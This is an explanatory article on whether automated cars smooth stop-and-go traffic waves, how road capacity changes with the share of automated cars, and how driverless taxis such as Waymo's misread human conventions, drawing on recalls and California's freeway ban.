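For the fleet, Lee and colleagues estimated how much fuel traffic burned per metre travelled on the mornings of 16 and 17 November, for each 200-metre section of road and 10-second interval. Controllers were on 38% of the time on the 16th and 78% on the 17th, when the drivers were more comfortable with them and traffic information reached the cars more reliably. If the fleet made up the same share of traffic as on the 18th, cars with active controllers were only about 1% of vehicles on the 16th and about 2% on the 17th.

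The waves did not disappear on either day, and the team had not expected them to. The single-car result suggests that the fleet had too few cars to smooth all the traffic. At 40 km/h and the traffic flows Nice and colleagues give, 600 metres of one lane holds about 22 to 30 cars. The fleet had one car for every 28 to 37 in its lanes, even counting fleet cars with the controller off. Even if every fleet car had done as well as the RAV4, parts of each lane would have been unaffected.

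Lee and colleagues write only that the controlled cars "may still have had some positive contribution", and cite specific episodes as support. At about 7:00 on the 16th, a wave shrank as it passed two active cars, grew as it passed four inactive ones, and shrank again when it reached several more active cars. At about 8:25 the same day, a large patch of high fuel use formed where every test car's controller was off. On the 17th there were no such clusters of inactive cars and no patches as large.

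The 7:00 episode is the most persuasive because the wave changed direction twice in step with the controllers, but it is only one wave, and the researchers picked it out afterwards. The 8:25 patch is weaker evidence because it lay between kilometres 5.0 and 6.5. Lee and colleagues point out that the road climbs between kilometres 5 and 6, which raises fuel use anyway.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. Hayat and colleagues explain that their controller could be engaged only above 20 mph, and that a close cut-in or hard braking ahead could disengage it, as with ordinary cruise control. Because bad traffic switches controllers off, inactive controllers and heavy fuel use would occur together even if smoothing saved no fuel.

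Comparing the two days doesn't settle the matter, since traffic on this road varies a great deal from day to day. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (2024) gives average speeds for six weekdays shortly after the test. They range from 27 to 38 mph, and rose from 29.6 mph on one Thursday to 38.5 mph the next day. The software also changed during the test week. Nice and colleagues count tens of versions and describe this rapid updating as a strength of their platform. It was useful for engineering, but it means the five days were not repeated trials of the same system. Nice and colleagues also state that they did not evaluate how well any of the algorithms worked.

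Other descriptions of the test are more confident. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page puts the share at about 5% and presents the test as demonstrating that this share can smooth waves and cut fuel use for everyone. *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025) likewise cites the test as having "demonstrated the effectiveness" of the approach. The published analysis supports neither statement. The summary of *CIRCLES*, the project's final report to the US Department of Energy, is closer to the evidence. It gives a local share of "upwards of 2%" and no figure for fuel saved.

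### Where the 15 to 20% comes from

News reports and talks often credit the test with energy savings of 15 to 20%. The figure comes from a 2025 account in which the Berkeley group that trained the controllers described a trend of savings of that size around the controlled cars. It applies to drivers near a controlled car, who appeared to use less fuel the closer behind it they were, and not to the motorway as a whole. The group calculated fuel use from the camera records with an energy model rather than measuring it directly, and acknowledged that precise measurement from so much video is difficult.

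Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) give another figure for the same work. In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, they compare published results and credit Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, with cutting carbon dioxide by 12 to 16% in the field and 35% in simulation. Carbon dioxide is proportional to fuel burned, so the field figures for the two roughly agree, but they come from the same few days of traffic and are not independent confirmation of each other.

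Ji and colleagues also provide a check on these figures. They took nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data from the same stretch of Interstate 24 in 2024, reconstructed typical trips from the average speeds, and calculated what would happen if every trip were as smooth as possible. Each smoothed trip had to start and finish at the same times and places as the original, without ever getting ahead of it or falling more than a tenth of a mile (160 metres) behind. Carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars would have fallen by 9.8 to 14.1% on average, depending on the lane. The potential reduction for trucks was about twice as large.

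This is roughly what perfect smoothing could save without shortening anyone's journey, given that limit on the gap. A looser limit would allow more, and a different emissions model would give different numbers. But if smoothing every car saves 10 to 14%, smoothing 2 or 3% of them is very unlikely to save 15 to 20% across the whole road. The ring experiments are also a poor guide to the possible savings because, according to Ji and colleagues, they had about seven waves per mile, around ten times as many as motorways usually have.

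### Field trials since 2022

No later motorway test with a comparable fleet appears to have been published. When Ji and colleagues surveyed the research in March 2026, Nashville's was the only field result they listed with more than one controlled vehicle. Later work on Interstate 24 has turned to roadside equipment instead. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to set the speed limits on electronic signs visible to every driver.

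In an older Dutch trial of that approach, which He and colleagues describe, engineers used variable speed limits on 14 km of the A12 motorway to slow the traffic approaching a wave, so that fewer cars would join it. The method dissolved some waves, but other kinds of jam often triggered it too, and in some cases the lower limit set off new waves further back. A car that slows down to absorb a wave could also set off new ones, so a fair test has to count the waves that controllers start as well as those they remove.

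### What a decisive test would look like

The basic weakness of the Nashville data is that when the controllers were on depended on drivers, software and traffic. A better experiment would randomly assign each car either to smooth traffic or to behave like ordinary cruise control, without telling the drivers which. The routes and software would stay the same throughout. The researchers would compare cars by assigned group, even if a driver later switched the system off, because otherwise bad traffic would again affect which cars ended up in each group. They would also choose their measures in advance, and include journey times and traffic in neighbouring lanes as well as fuel use.

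The draw could happen each time a car entered the instrumented stretch. Nice and colleagues show 323 such passes in one two-hour morning, so a week would yield well over a thousand, enough to measure the effect on the drivers just behind. The comparison would probably understate the total benefit, though, because an active car would also smooth the traffic around inactive cars further back, shrinking the measured difference between active and inactive cars.

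To measure the effect on the whole road, all the controllers would have to be on or off together. Switching them every half hour would not work well, because a wave moving at 10 to 20 km/h takes 20 to 40 minutes to cross the four miles of cameras, so waves from one period would carry over into the next. Whole mornings would have to be randomly assigned to smoothing or no smoothing instead. Suppose fuel use varied from day to day as much as average speed did on the six days in *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves*, where the standard deviation was about 16% of the mean. Having an 80% chance of detecting a 10% saving would then take about 40 mornings with smoothing and 40 without, compared with the five mornings the Nashville fleet drove. Fewer would be needed if the analysis adjusted for weather and traffic volume.

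## How does the effect depend on the share of automated vehicles?

In Arizona, one controlled car among about 20 weakened stop-and-go waves on a circular track. In Nashville, a fleet making up 2 or 3% of traffic left the waves in place. In a Chinese experiment, automated cars made up half of a line of cars and had no clear effect on how waves grew. The share needed depends on how the automated cars drive, and with some kinds of controller no share is enough, so the Arizona and Nashville results don't establish a general threshold of around 5%.

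### The share at which waves shrink

The gains of successive cars multiply, so a short calculation gives the share. Suppose every human driver has gain *h* and every automated car has gain *m*. In a line of *N* cars with a machine share of *p*, an oscillation passes through (1 − *p*)*N* people and *pN* machines, so

total gain = *h*^((1 − *p*)*N*) × *m*^(*pN*)

The oscillation shrinks if the total is below 1. Taking logarithms gives (1 − *p*) ln *h* + *p* ln *m* < 0, which rearranges to

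*p* > ln *h* ÷ (ln *h* − ln *m*)

The length of the line cancels out. The table shows the result for a gain of 1.04, as in the earlier example, and for a gain of 1.10, which represents less steady drivers.

| Gain of each automated car | Share needed if people have gain 1.04 | Share needed if people have gain 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 15% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 43% | 65% |
| 1 or more | No share is enough | No share is enough |

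One car with a gain of 0.43 offsets as much growth as 16 cars with a gain of 0.95, so a claim such as "5% is enough" means little without a description of the controller.

A share below the threshold can still help. If human drivers have a gain of 1.04 and a fifth of cars are automated with a gain of 0.95, oscillations still grow, but over 100 cars they become about 8 times as large instead of 50. Unlike the tipping point of a convention, where people change what they do, the threshold is only the point where slow growth turns into slow decay.

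The formula assumes that the oscillations are small, that everyone stays in one lane, and that each car's gain is the same whichever car is in front. Gain varies with frequency, so the condition has to hold separately for each frequency that people amplify. Under these assumptions, the order of the cars doesn't affect the size of the oscillation at the end of the line, but it does affect how large it gets on the way. After 60 human drivers in a row with a gain of 1.04, an oscillation is about ten times its original size, and the next automated car may not have a large enough gap to absorb it. The formula also covers only disturbances that come from ahead, but real drivers also add new ones.

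### Six automated cars in lines of different lengths

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow*, tested several shares of automated vehicles on a straight 1.5 km track in China. They spread six cars with programmable speed control evenly through lines of 7, 10, 13 and 20 vehicles. The first vehicle held a constant 20 or 30 km/h, so any oscillation had to start among the followers. For comparison, people drove the same lines with the automation off. Zheng and colleagues told the drivers to follow closely, as in rush hour.

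The table gives the standard deviation of the line's average speed, in km/h, first with people driving and then with automation switched on in six cars. The share of automated vehicles excludes the first vehicle.

| Vehicles in line | Machine share | At 20 km/h | At 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 0.19 (no comparison) | 0.22 (no comparison) |
| 10 | 67% | 1.62 to 0.42 | 1.80 to 0.56 |
| 13 | 50% | 1.09 to 1.04 | 1.49 to 1.12 |
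| 20 | 32% | 1.12 to 1.10 | 2.31 to 1.12 |

Zheng and colleagues also measured how much each car's speed varied and how this variation grew along the line. In the line of 10 cars, it grew much more slowly with the automation on. In the lines of 13 and 20, they found no significant difference. At 30 km/h, the average speed of the longest line varied only half as much with automation, but that comparison includes just two runs without it.

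These cars were not built to damp waves strongly, so their results don't show that a share of 32 or 50% is too small in general. Their software kept a gap of 1.5 seconds and responded to the speed difference with the car ahead. In the notation of the optimal velocity model, the settings were *a* = 0.45, *k* = 0.67 and *c* = 0.3. Waves grow when *k* exceeds *a*/2 + *c*, which here is 0.525, so the controller amplified slow oscillations slightly. Its gain peaks at about 1.02, for oscillations with a period of about 25 seconds, and delays in the engine and brakes would raise it further. With a gain above 1, waves should grow slightly even in a line made up entirely of these cars, as they did in the line of seven.

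A different setting could have changed the result. Without delays, raising *c* to about 0.45 would bring the controller to the edge of stability. In simulations, Zheng and colleagues found that oscillations grew more slowly when the cars responded more strongly to speed differences. In *Implementation and Experimental Validation of Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues used a more sophisticated controller on miniature robot cars and damped waves with one or a few of them. However, they used a car-following formula in place of human drivers, so the experiment only shows what a controller can do when the surrounding cars behave predictably.

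In the Chinese experiment, the automated cars made traffic steadier but also lengthened the line. At 20 km/h, the line of 10 was 133 metres long with automation on and 102 metres with people driving. At a given speed, a line that is 30% longer carries fewer cars past a point each hour. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and throughput that depends on the settings. In their simulations of the 20-vehicle line, raising *c* from 0.3 to 1 made traffic steadier and also shortened the line slightly, from 252.5 to 247.4 metres.

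### Cruise control that makes waves grow

Most automated cars on the road run software that a manufacturer wrote for comfort and safety. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) tested seven 2018 models from two makers. Each car followed a lead car that changed speed on a schedule, and the researchers fitted a car-following model to more than 1,200 miles of recordings. All seven cars amplified disturbances at both their shortest and longest gap settings.

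The researchers then put seven cars of one model in a line behind a lead car, with cruise control at the shortest gap setting. When the lead car slowed from 50 mph to 44 mph, each follower slowed more than the one in front. The last fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, and its driver had to take over. The slowdown had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph over seven cars, an average increase of about 23% per car. The last car slowed more than the fitted model had predicted, so the other six car models may also be less stable than their fitted models predict.

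Adding such cars makes waves worse only if their gain is higher than that of the drivers they replace. Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers for comparison, and they warn that commercial systems might still do better than people. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) modelled the cruise control of a 2015 electric car and found that a system can amplify some disturbances and damp others. Fuel measurements also conflict. Zheng and colleagues review one motorway test in which cars on cruise control used 2.7 to 20.5% more energy than when people drove, and another set of tests in which automated cars always used less fuel.

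Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, reviewed this research and concluded that the cruise control in commercial cars still amplifies disturbances. They attributed this to manufacturers choosing smooth, comfortable driving, which makes the systems slow to respond. In a Swedish test of five cars from four manufacturers, the response delay was 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. In another test, seven cars drove almost 500 km on public roads, and lines of more than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk collisions.

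It is less clear whether the newest cars behave this way. The tests of commercial cars that Korbmacher and colleagues cite all appeared by 2021, and no similar test of later cars seems to have been published. The best recent evidence is indirect. In November 2026 Lyu and colleagues published a model fitted to more than ten million short recordings of one vehicle following another, from data sets released between 2020 and 2024. They found that individual cars amplified only mildly. At 20 and 30 m/s (72 and 108 km/h) the typical car did not amplify, but automated cars were more likely than human drivers to amplify strongly.

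Mild amplification adds up over a long line. Lyu and colleagues simulated lines of 100 vehicles. For the mixes of cars that amplified most, about one line in 20 enlarged a disturbance at least 3.5 times at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The same share enlarged it at least 1.4 times or so at 20 m/s, and the factor was under 1.05 at 30 m/s. This growth is far gentler than in the test by Gunter and colleagues, but the two results are hard to compare. Lyu and colleagues found growth in disturbances that last about a minute or longer, but their model is based on four-second recordings, so it has to extrapolate. Only a test with a long line of current cars could settle the question.

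### Why road capacity rises late

Automated cars can also affect how many vehicles a road carries. Simulations have mostly found that ordinary adaptive cruise control has little effect on capacity, because it leaves gaps about as long as a human driver does. Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds a radio link that signals braking ahead almost at once, so a car can follow safely at a shorter distance. The link also helps damp waves. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a test in which four cars amplified disturbances with ordinary adaptive cruise control and damped them with the cooperative kind.

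*Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) estimated the effect on capacity. Teams in Berkeley and Delft built separate simulators, calibrated them on a motorway near Sacramento, and used them to measure the most traffic a four-lane road could carry with no slip roads in use. The table's figures are in vehicles per lane per hour, and the last column is a simple calculation explained below.

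| Share of equipped cars | Berkeley simulator | Delft simulator | Chance pairing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,120 | 2,124 | 2,120 |
| 20% | 2,209 | 2,222 | 2,153 |
| 40% | 2,415 | 2,353 | 2,260 |
| 60% | 2,723 | 2,620 | 2,464 |
| 80% | 3,106 | 3,092 | 2,821 |
| 100% | 3,465 | 3,824 | 3,465 |

In the Berkeley results, equipping the first 40% of cars delivers only about a fifth of the total gain. The main reason is that an equipped car can follow closely only if the car ahead is also equipped and can send it data. With cars in random order, a share *p*² of neighbouring pairs meets this condition, which is 4% of pairs when 20% of cars are equipped. Capacity is 3,600 divided by the average time in seconds between successive cars. In the Berkeley simulator this time is 1.70 seconds with no equipped cars and 1.04 seconds with only equipped cars, so chance pairing gives

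capacity = 3,600 ÷ (1.70 − 0.66*p*²)

This reproduces the slow start and the late rise, but both simulators show larger gains at middle shares, so pairing cannot be the whole explanation.

If the gain comes late because equipped cars have too few cars they can follow closely, then giving human-driven cars a radio transmitter should produce it at a lower share. Liu and colleagues simulated this. Every equipped car could then closely follow the car ahead, even if a human was driving it, which replaces *p*² in the formula with *p*. The formula then gives 2,298 vehicles at a share of 20% and 2,510 at 40%, and the simulator gave 2,293 and 2,492. At 80%, the transmitters added almost nothing because most cars already had an equipped car ahead.

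Capacity rises smoothly with the share of automated vehicles, so any threshold a source names is a chosen point on a curve. The U.S. Department of Transportation, for example, summarises a different model in which capacity improves once 40% of cars are equipped. Both simulators used by Liu and colleagues show a gain of 4 to 5% at a 20% share, which a traffic planner could reasonably count or ignore.

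### Why it matters where the automated cars are

Grouping equipped cars is another way to get the gain at a lower share. In a random order, a run of equipped cars contains 1.25 cars on average when 20% are equipped and five when 80% are. A dedicated lane makes these runs longer. Xiao, Wang and van Arem (2020) studied one for this reason in *Traffic Flow Impacts of Converting an HOV Lane*, since the benefits are marginal at low shares. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, dedicated lanes helped most at shares of 40 and 60%. At 20%, too few cars were equipped to fill one lane of four, and at 80%, the remaining lanes lost about as much capacity as the dedicated lanes gained.

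Long runs of closely spaced cars also get in the way of other traffic. Liu and colleagues tested several limits on run length, with every car equipped and a one-second gap between runs. Just past a slip road, the motorway carried 3,465 vehicles per lane per hour with runs of up to 15 cars, but 2,824 with runs of up to 25. Drivers joining the motorway could not find a space between the longer runs, and when they forced their way in, traffic broke down.

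If automated cars damp traffic waves, spreading them evenly prevents long stretches of human drivers in which a wave can grow. If they amplify waves, a group of them can turn a small disturbance into a large one before a human driver can absorb it. Lyu and colleagues found the most amplification when the share of automated cars was high and those cars were bunched together. In their model, a car's response depends partly on the kind of car it is following, and bunching creates more pairs in which one automated car follows another. Alternating automated and human-driven cars partly interrupted the growth of waves.

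The effect also depends on speed. In the data that Lyu and colleagues used, automated cars kept longer gaps than people at 10 m/s and shorter ones at 20 and 30 m/s. A higher share of automated cars therefore reduced the flow of slow traffic and increased the flow of fast traffic, so there was no gain in congestion, where extra capacity would be most useful. Lyu and colleagues caution that differences between roads may explain part of this contrast, because the high-speed recordings of automated cars came largely from motorways.

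Share, order and speed don't capture the differences between individual automated cars. In *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, Zhao and Yu (2025) fitted the same car-following model to human drivers and to cars on adaptive cruise control. Most of the automated cars responded less strongly than most of the human drivers to a difference in speed with the car ahead, which in theory makes waves more likely to grow. But two individual vehicles could differ by more than the average automated car differed from the average human driver. The human drivers were on an experimental ring and the automated cars were on real roads, so the setting may explain some of the difference between the averages. The variation within each group is still a good reason to apply the share formula to the average of ln(gain) over the actual cars, instead of assuming one gain for all human drivers and another for all automated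 cars.

### How extra capacity can delay everyone

Journeys can get slower even if automated cars increase capacity, because drivers choose the route that is fastest for themselves, and extra capacity on one road can draw them into a bottleneck elsewhere. This is a version of Braess's paradox, in which building a new road increases everyone's travel time. Mehr and Horowitz showed how automation can cause it in a network of five roads in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State* (2019).

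Six units of traffic travel from A to D, either through B or through C. The delay on each road depends on the flow of traffic using it:

- A to B and C to D are narrow, with a delay of 10 × flow.
- B to D and A to C are long and wide, with a delay of 50 + flow.
- A connecting road from B to C has a delay of 10 + 50 × (flow of human-driven cars) + 1 × (flow of automated cars), because automated cars can follow one another closely there.

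A car that takes the connecting road avoids both long roads but uses both narrow ones, where it slows everybody else. Traffic settles when no driver can save time by changing route, and every route in use then takes equally long.

| | Flow on connecting road | Delay per car | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting road closed | 0 | 83.0 | 498.0 |
| No automated cars | 0.23 | 84.1 | 504.3 |
| 10% automated, all using the connecting road | 0.76 | 86.4 | 518.6 |
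| All cars automated | 2.00 | 92.0 | 552.0 |

Mehr and Horowitz give the totals of 504.3 and 518.6, and the other rows follow from the same equations. (Their printed capacity for the connecting road does not produce these totals and appears to be a misprint for 0.02, though delay also rises slightly with the printed value.) With 10% of cars automated, the connecting road can take more traffic, so more drivers use it and the narrow roads fill up. Journeys take longer for everyone, including people in automated cars.

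The increase at 10% is possible but not inevitable. If the automated cars all stayed on the two outer routes, total delay would remain at 504.3, and none of them could save time by switching. A company that routes a whole fleet could in principle choose that outcome. But once every car is automated, selfish routing can produce only the worst outcome in the table.

Mehr and Horowitz also proved that a higher share of automated vehicles never increases total delay if everyone has the same start and destination and automation raises the capacity of every road in the same proportion. With several starts and destinations, total delay can increase even when all roads gain equally. In their example, a wealthy neighbourhood adopts automated cars first, and its residents' trips get faster while people on other routes lose time and total delay rises. If all roads gain in the same proportion and delay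 rises linearly with flow, they showed that total delay can never be more than a third higher than it was without automation. Avoiding this increase altogether may require someone to manage routes for the whole network, since each car is already taking its own fastest route.

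## What goes wrong when machines follow rules and people follow custom?

When a driverless car meets a person at a crossing or a police officer in the road, each side has to read the other's movements. If they follow different conventions, they fail to coordinate, which is known as a convention mismatch.

The known failures of this sort fall into four kinds:

- The car misses or misreads a human signal.
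- The car sends a signal that it does not mean, usually by stopping.
- The car keeps to the letter of a rule where custom departs from it.
- The car fails to recognise someone who has taken charge of the road for a few minutes.

Some cases fit more than one of these descriptions, but the distinction is useful because the fixes differ. Better prediction of what people want helps a car that misreads their signals, but it doesn't stop people from misreading the car.

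### Misreading a school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and pulls in the arm. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses but drove on too early. Waymo gives the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety.

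Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a Waymo could stop for a school bus that had put out its stop arm, then calculate while waiting that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive past the bus to clear the way, even though children might be getting off.

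The car had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly, but its software misjudged what the bus driver wanted. It treated a bus with its stop arm out, whose driver needs everyone to stay still, like a bus stuck in traffic, whose driver needs the car ahead to move. The case also complicates the usual picture of machines rigidly following rules, because programmed courtesy led the car to break one.

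Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. By 17 November 2025 it had updated every affected car so that staying still for a school bus took priority over keeping out of the way. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars, and that most of the violations had happened after the update. The later violations may have had other causes, so they don't prove that Waymo's diagnosis was wrong, but the update clearly didn't fix the whole problem.

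### When a stop looks like an offer

Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, has studied how self-driving cars deal with other road users. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he says that driving slowly or quickly to show intentions is a fundamental skill, and that computers struggle with this kind of interaction. He explains in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) that people combine such cues to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests.

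In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied yielding in 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars, which they analysed sequence by sequence (University of Copenhagen, 2023). Some cars did not give way when they should have, and others did not go when somebody gave way to them. The study is good evidence of how these encounters fail, but not of how often, because people choose which drives to film and upload, and awkward encounters make better videos than dull ones.

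Brown's article for The Conversation says these cars tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they detect an apparent problem. Other drivers read meaning into a stop, though an engineer may see it as a neutral fallback for when the software finds no clearly safe action. Suppose a driverless car stops before a narrow gap between parked cars because its software cannot identify a bin bag in the road. An oncoming driver thinks the car is giving way and enters the gap. The software then classifies the bag as harmless, the car sets off, and the two end up facing each other in the gap.

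A long stop causes a different problem because people have nothing to respond to. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) reproduced a social media post by Jose Fermoso about six cars that had stopped at a San Francisco junction for 20 minutes, two of them on the wrong side of the road. The cars belonged to Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that has since lost its Californian driverless permits. Traffic came to a standstill and, in Fermoso's words, "people didn't know what to do". One post about a friend's video is weak evidence, and it doesn't explain why the cars stopped, but it does describe how people nearby reacted, which a company's own data would probably miss.

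### Stuck at a four-way stop

At an American four-way stop, every driver must stop, and whoever arrived first goes first. In practice, many drivers only slow to a crawl, and those who do stop often edge forward to claim their turn. In 2015, *The New York Times* reported that a test car from Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, had got stuck at such a junction in 2009 because its software was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward.

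The car followed the written rule more faithfully than anyone else there, but it took a full stop to mean that another driver was giving way, and the people at the junction showed that differently. As a rough calculation, if three other cars are each completely stationary half the time, independently of one another, all three are stationary at once only one-eighth of the time. A machine that needs all three to hold still for a few seconds could wait a very long time, because new cars keep arriving.

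Google's engineers found a legal way for their car to take its turn at four-way stops. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2011 that if other drivers did not let the car go, it advanced a little to show them what it intended to do. Four-way stops are unlikely to still be a general obstacle, given how many rides Waymo's cars complete every day. It is harder to decide whether a machine should also copy customs that break the law, such as rolling through stop signs, and how it should handle drivers who learn that a cautious car will always wait.

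### The traffic break on Interstate 280

Police sometimes need an empty stretch of freeway so that somebody can remove debris or clear a crash. They can create one with a traffic break, also known as a rolling road block. In California, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more Highway Patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass them.

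Suppose a patrol car starts weaving two miles before some debris and leads the traffic at 20 mph, while the cars already ahead continue at 60 mph. The last of those cars passes the debris after two minutes, and the patrol car arrives after six, so a crew has four minutes on an empty road. A driver who passes the patrol car halfway along and speeds up to 60 mph reaches the debris after four minutes, when the crew is in the middle of the work.

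The police can't post a fixed sign for a traffic break because they decide on it at short notice, wherever the obstruction is, and the edge of the closure moves with the patrol car. Most drivers have never read a rule about it. Hogan had not heard of the practice before moving to California and found the first one confusing, but slowed down and stayed behind anyway, reasoning that an officer swerving across the road with lights on probably did not want to be passed. In this situation, a newcomer can rely on a very general custom of letting the police lead when they do something strange in front of you.

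In early November 2026 a Waymo with no driver met a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, describes a video of the encounter, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds the detail about the shoulder, the strip at the edge of the road. Put together, their accounts give this sequence:

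1. Two patrol cars began swerving between lanes to slow the traffic.
2. The Waymo came up in the fast lane and tried to pass them.
3. An officer swerved in front of it.
4. The Waymo tried to steer around the patrol car and drove briefly onto the shoulder.
5. The police blocked that route as well and held the car back.

The officer swerved to tell drivers to stay behind. Judging from the video, the Waymo's software seems to have classed the patrol car as an erratic vehicle and tried to get clear of it. That would explain why the encounter escalated. Each new swerve would have given the car another reason to get away, so the officer's attempts to make the message clearer would have made the car's behaviour worse. Barmann asks whether Waymo's cars recognise the police only when their lights are flashing. If the lights were off on Interstate 280, the weaving was the main cue that a traffic break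 was under way.

Automated cars can have a similar problem when an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something briefly came between them. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. A human driver treats a raised hand as binding until the officer changes the signal, even if a lorry passes in between. Software that relies too heavily on what the car can see at each moment may lose the instruction when the officer is hidden from view.

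Making cars more obedient would not be enough. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer diverts it onto a freeway where it is not permitted to drive.

### The freeway ban and the recalls

The video from Interstate 280 attracted the most attention, but the Californian authorities were at least as concerned about construction zones. In the other incident they singled out, three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety", based on repeated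 entries into zones where people were working.

Accounts differ on the dates of the two incidents. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Highway 101 entries to 5 November and the police encounter to the next day. Barmann places the police encounter early the following week, which would be 9 or 10 November. Waymo's recall documents, as Rivers summarises them, list eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November.

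NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 earlier entries into construction zones. In April, six Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both.

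After restricting freeway driving, Waymo updated its software in June. It resumed freeway rides on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The June update also improved how the cars responded to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. In a traffic break, a patrol car starts weaving well before the place the police want to protect, so a car behind it on an open freeway might not have met that condition.

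The construction cases should not be counted as convention mismatch, because cones and closure signs are formal traffic controls that drivers can understand without knowing any unwritten custom. In some cases the software failed to recognise the zone, which is a fault in perception. In others it ranked another hazard higher, which resembles the school bus fault, in which the car also detected what mattered but acted on something less important. The state's ban is therefore good evidence that Waymo had not solved freeway closures, but weaker evidence about custom, which only the police encounter bears on directly.

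The construction cases also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three together on Highway 101. Waymo's cars run nearly identical software, so a closure layout that misleads one is likely to mislead the next, while a human driver may well read a closure correctly after another has misread it.

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the California order applied to Waymo's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo had been offering freeway rides in five areas, and it paused them in the other states too. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

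On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. One concerned junctions where somebody directs traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the software update for it on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways while Waymo worked on a lasting repair. The DMV has set no date for the cars to return to Californian freeways, and first wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

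Waymo described the events as "largely isolated incidents" and said they had caused no injuries or collisions. Nobody can say whether 11 entries in about six weeks is a high rate without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove and how often human drivers enter closed lanes. The lack of injuries is only partly reassuring. Hogan thinks a Waymo would probably have avoided hitting anyone, but also points out that workers and police may be treating the road as closed. If they have stopped watching for traffic, they are relying on every car to stay out.

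### Crash rates and rear-end collisions

Waymo's broader defence is its crash record. In the company's latest comparison, which Potter reports, its cars operating without a human driver had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance.

The difference is large enough that modest errors in the comparison would not remove it. Still, the figures come from the company, and they depend on choosing human drivers who use similar roads in similar conditions. They are also weaker evidence about freeways than about city streets, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and has since suspended them twice. Claims Journal notes that two federal agencies are investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Automated-vehicle companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA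 in 12 months, according to a California State Assembly document, but that total combines several companies and is not a rate per mile, so it can't be compared with the record of human drivers.

Rear-end collisions seem to offer more direct evidence of mismatch. In California's early crash reports, they made up more than half of all collisions involving automated cars, and usually a person had driven into the back of the automated car. This may be because automated cars brake where a human driver would not, which surprises the driver behind. But the share of rear-end collisions could also rise without any mismatch in custom if automated cars cause fewer crashes themselves, because crashes caused by other people would then make up more of the total.

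The table shows this with invented crash counts over equal distances. In both automated columns, the cars avoid 80% of the crashes that don't involve being hit from behind. In the last column, they also brake in ways that surprise people, so people hit them from behind twice as often.

| | Human-driven cars | Automated cars, no mismatch | Automated cars, with mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another driver hits the car from behind | 20 | 20 | 40 |
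| All other crashes | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 36 | 56 |
| Share hit from behind | 20% | 56% | 71% |

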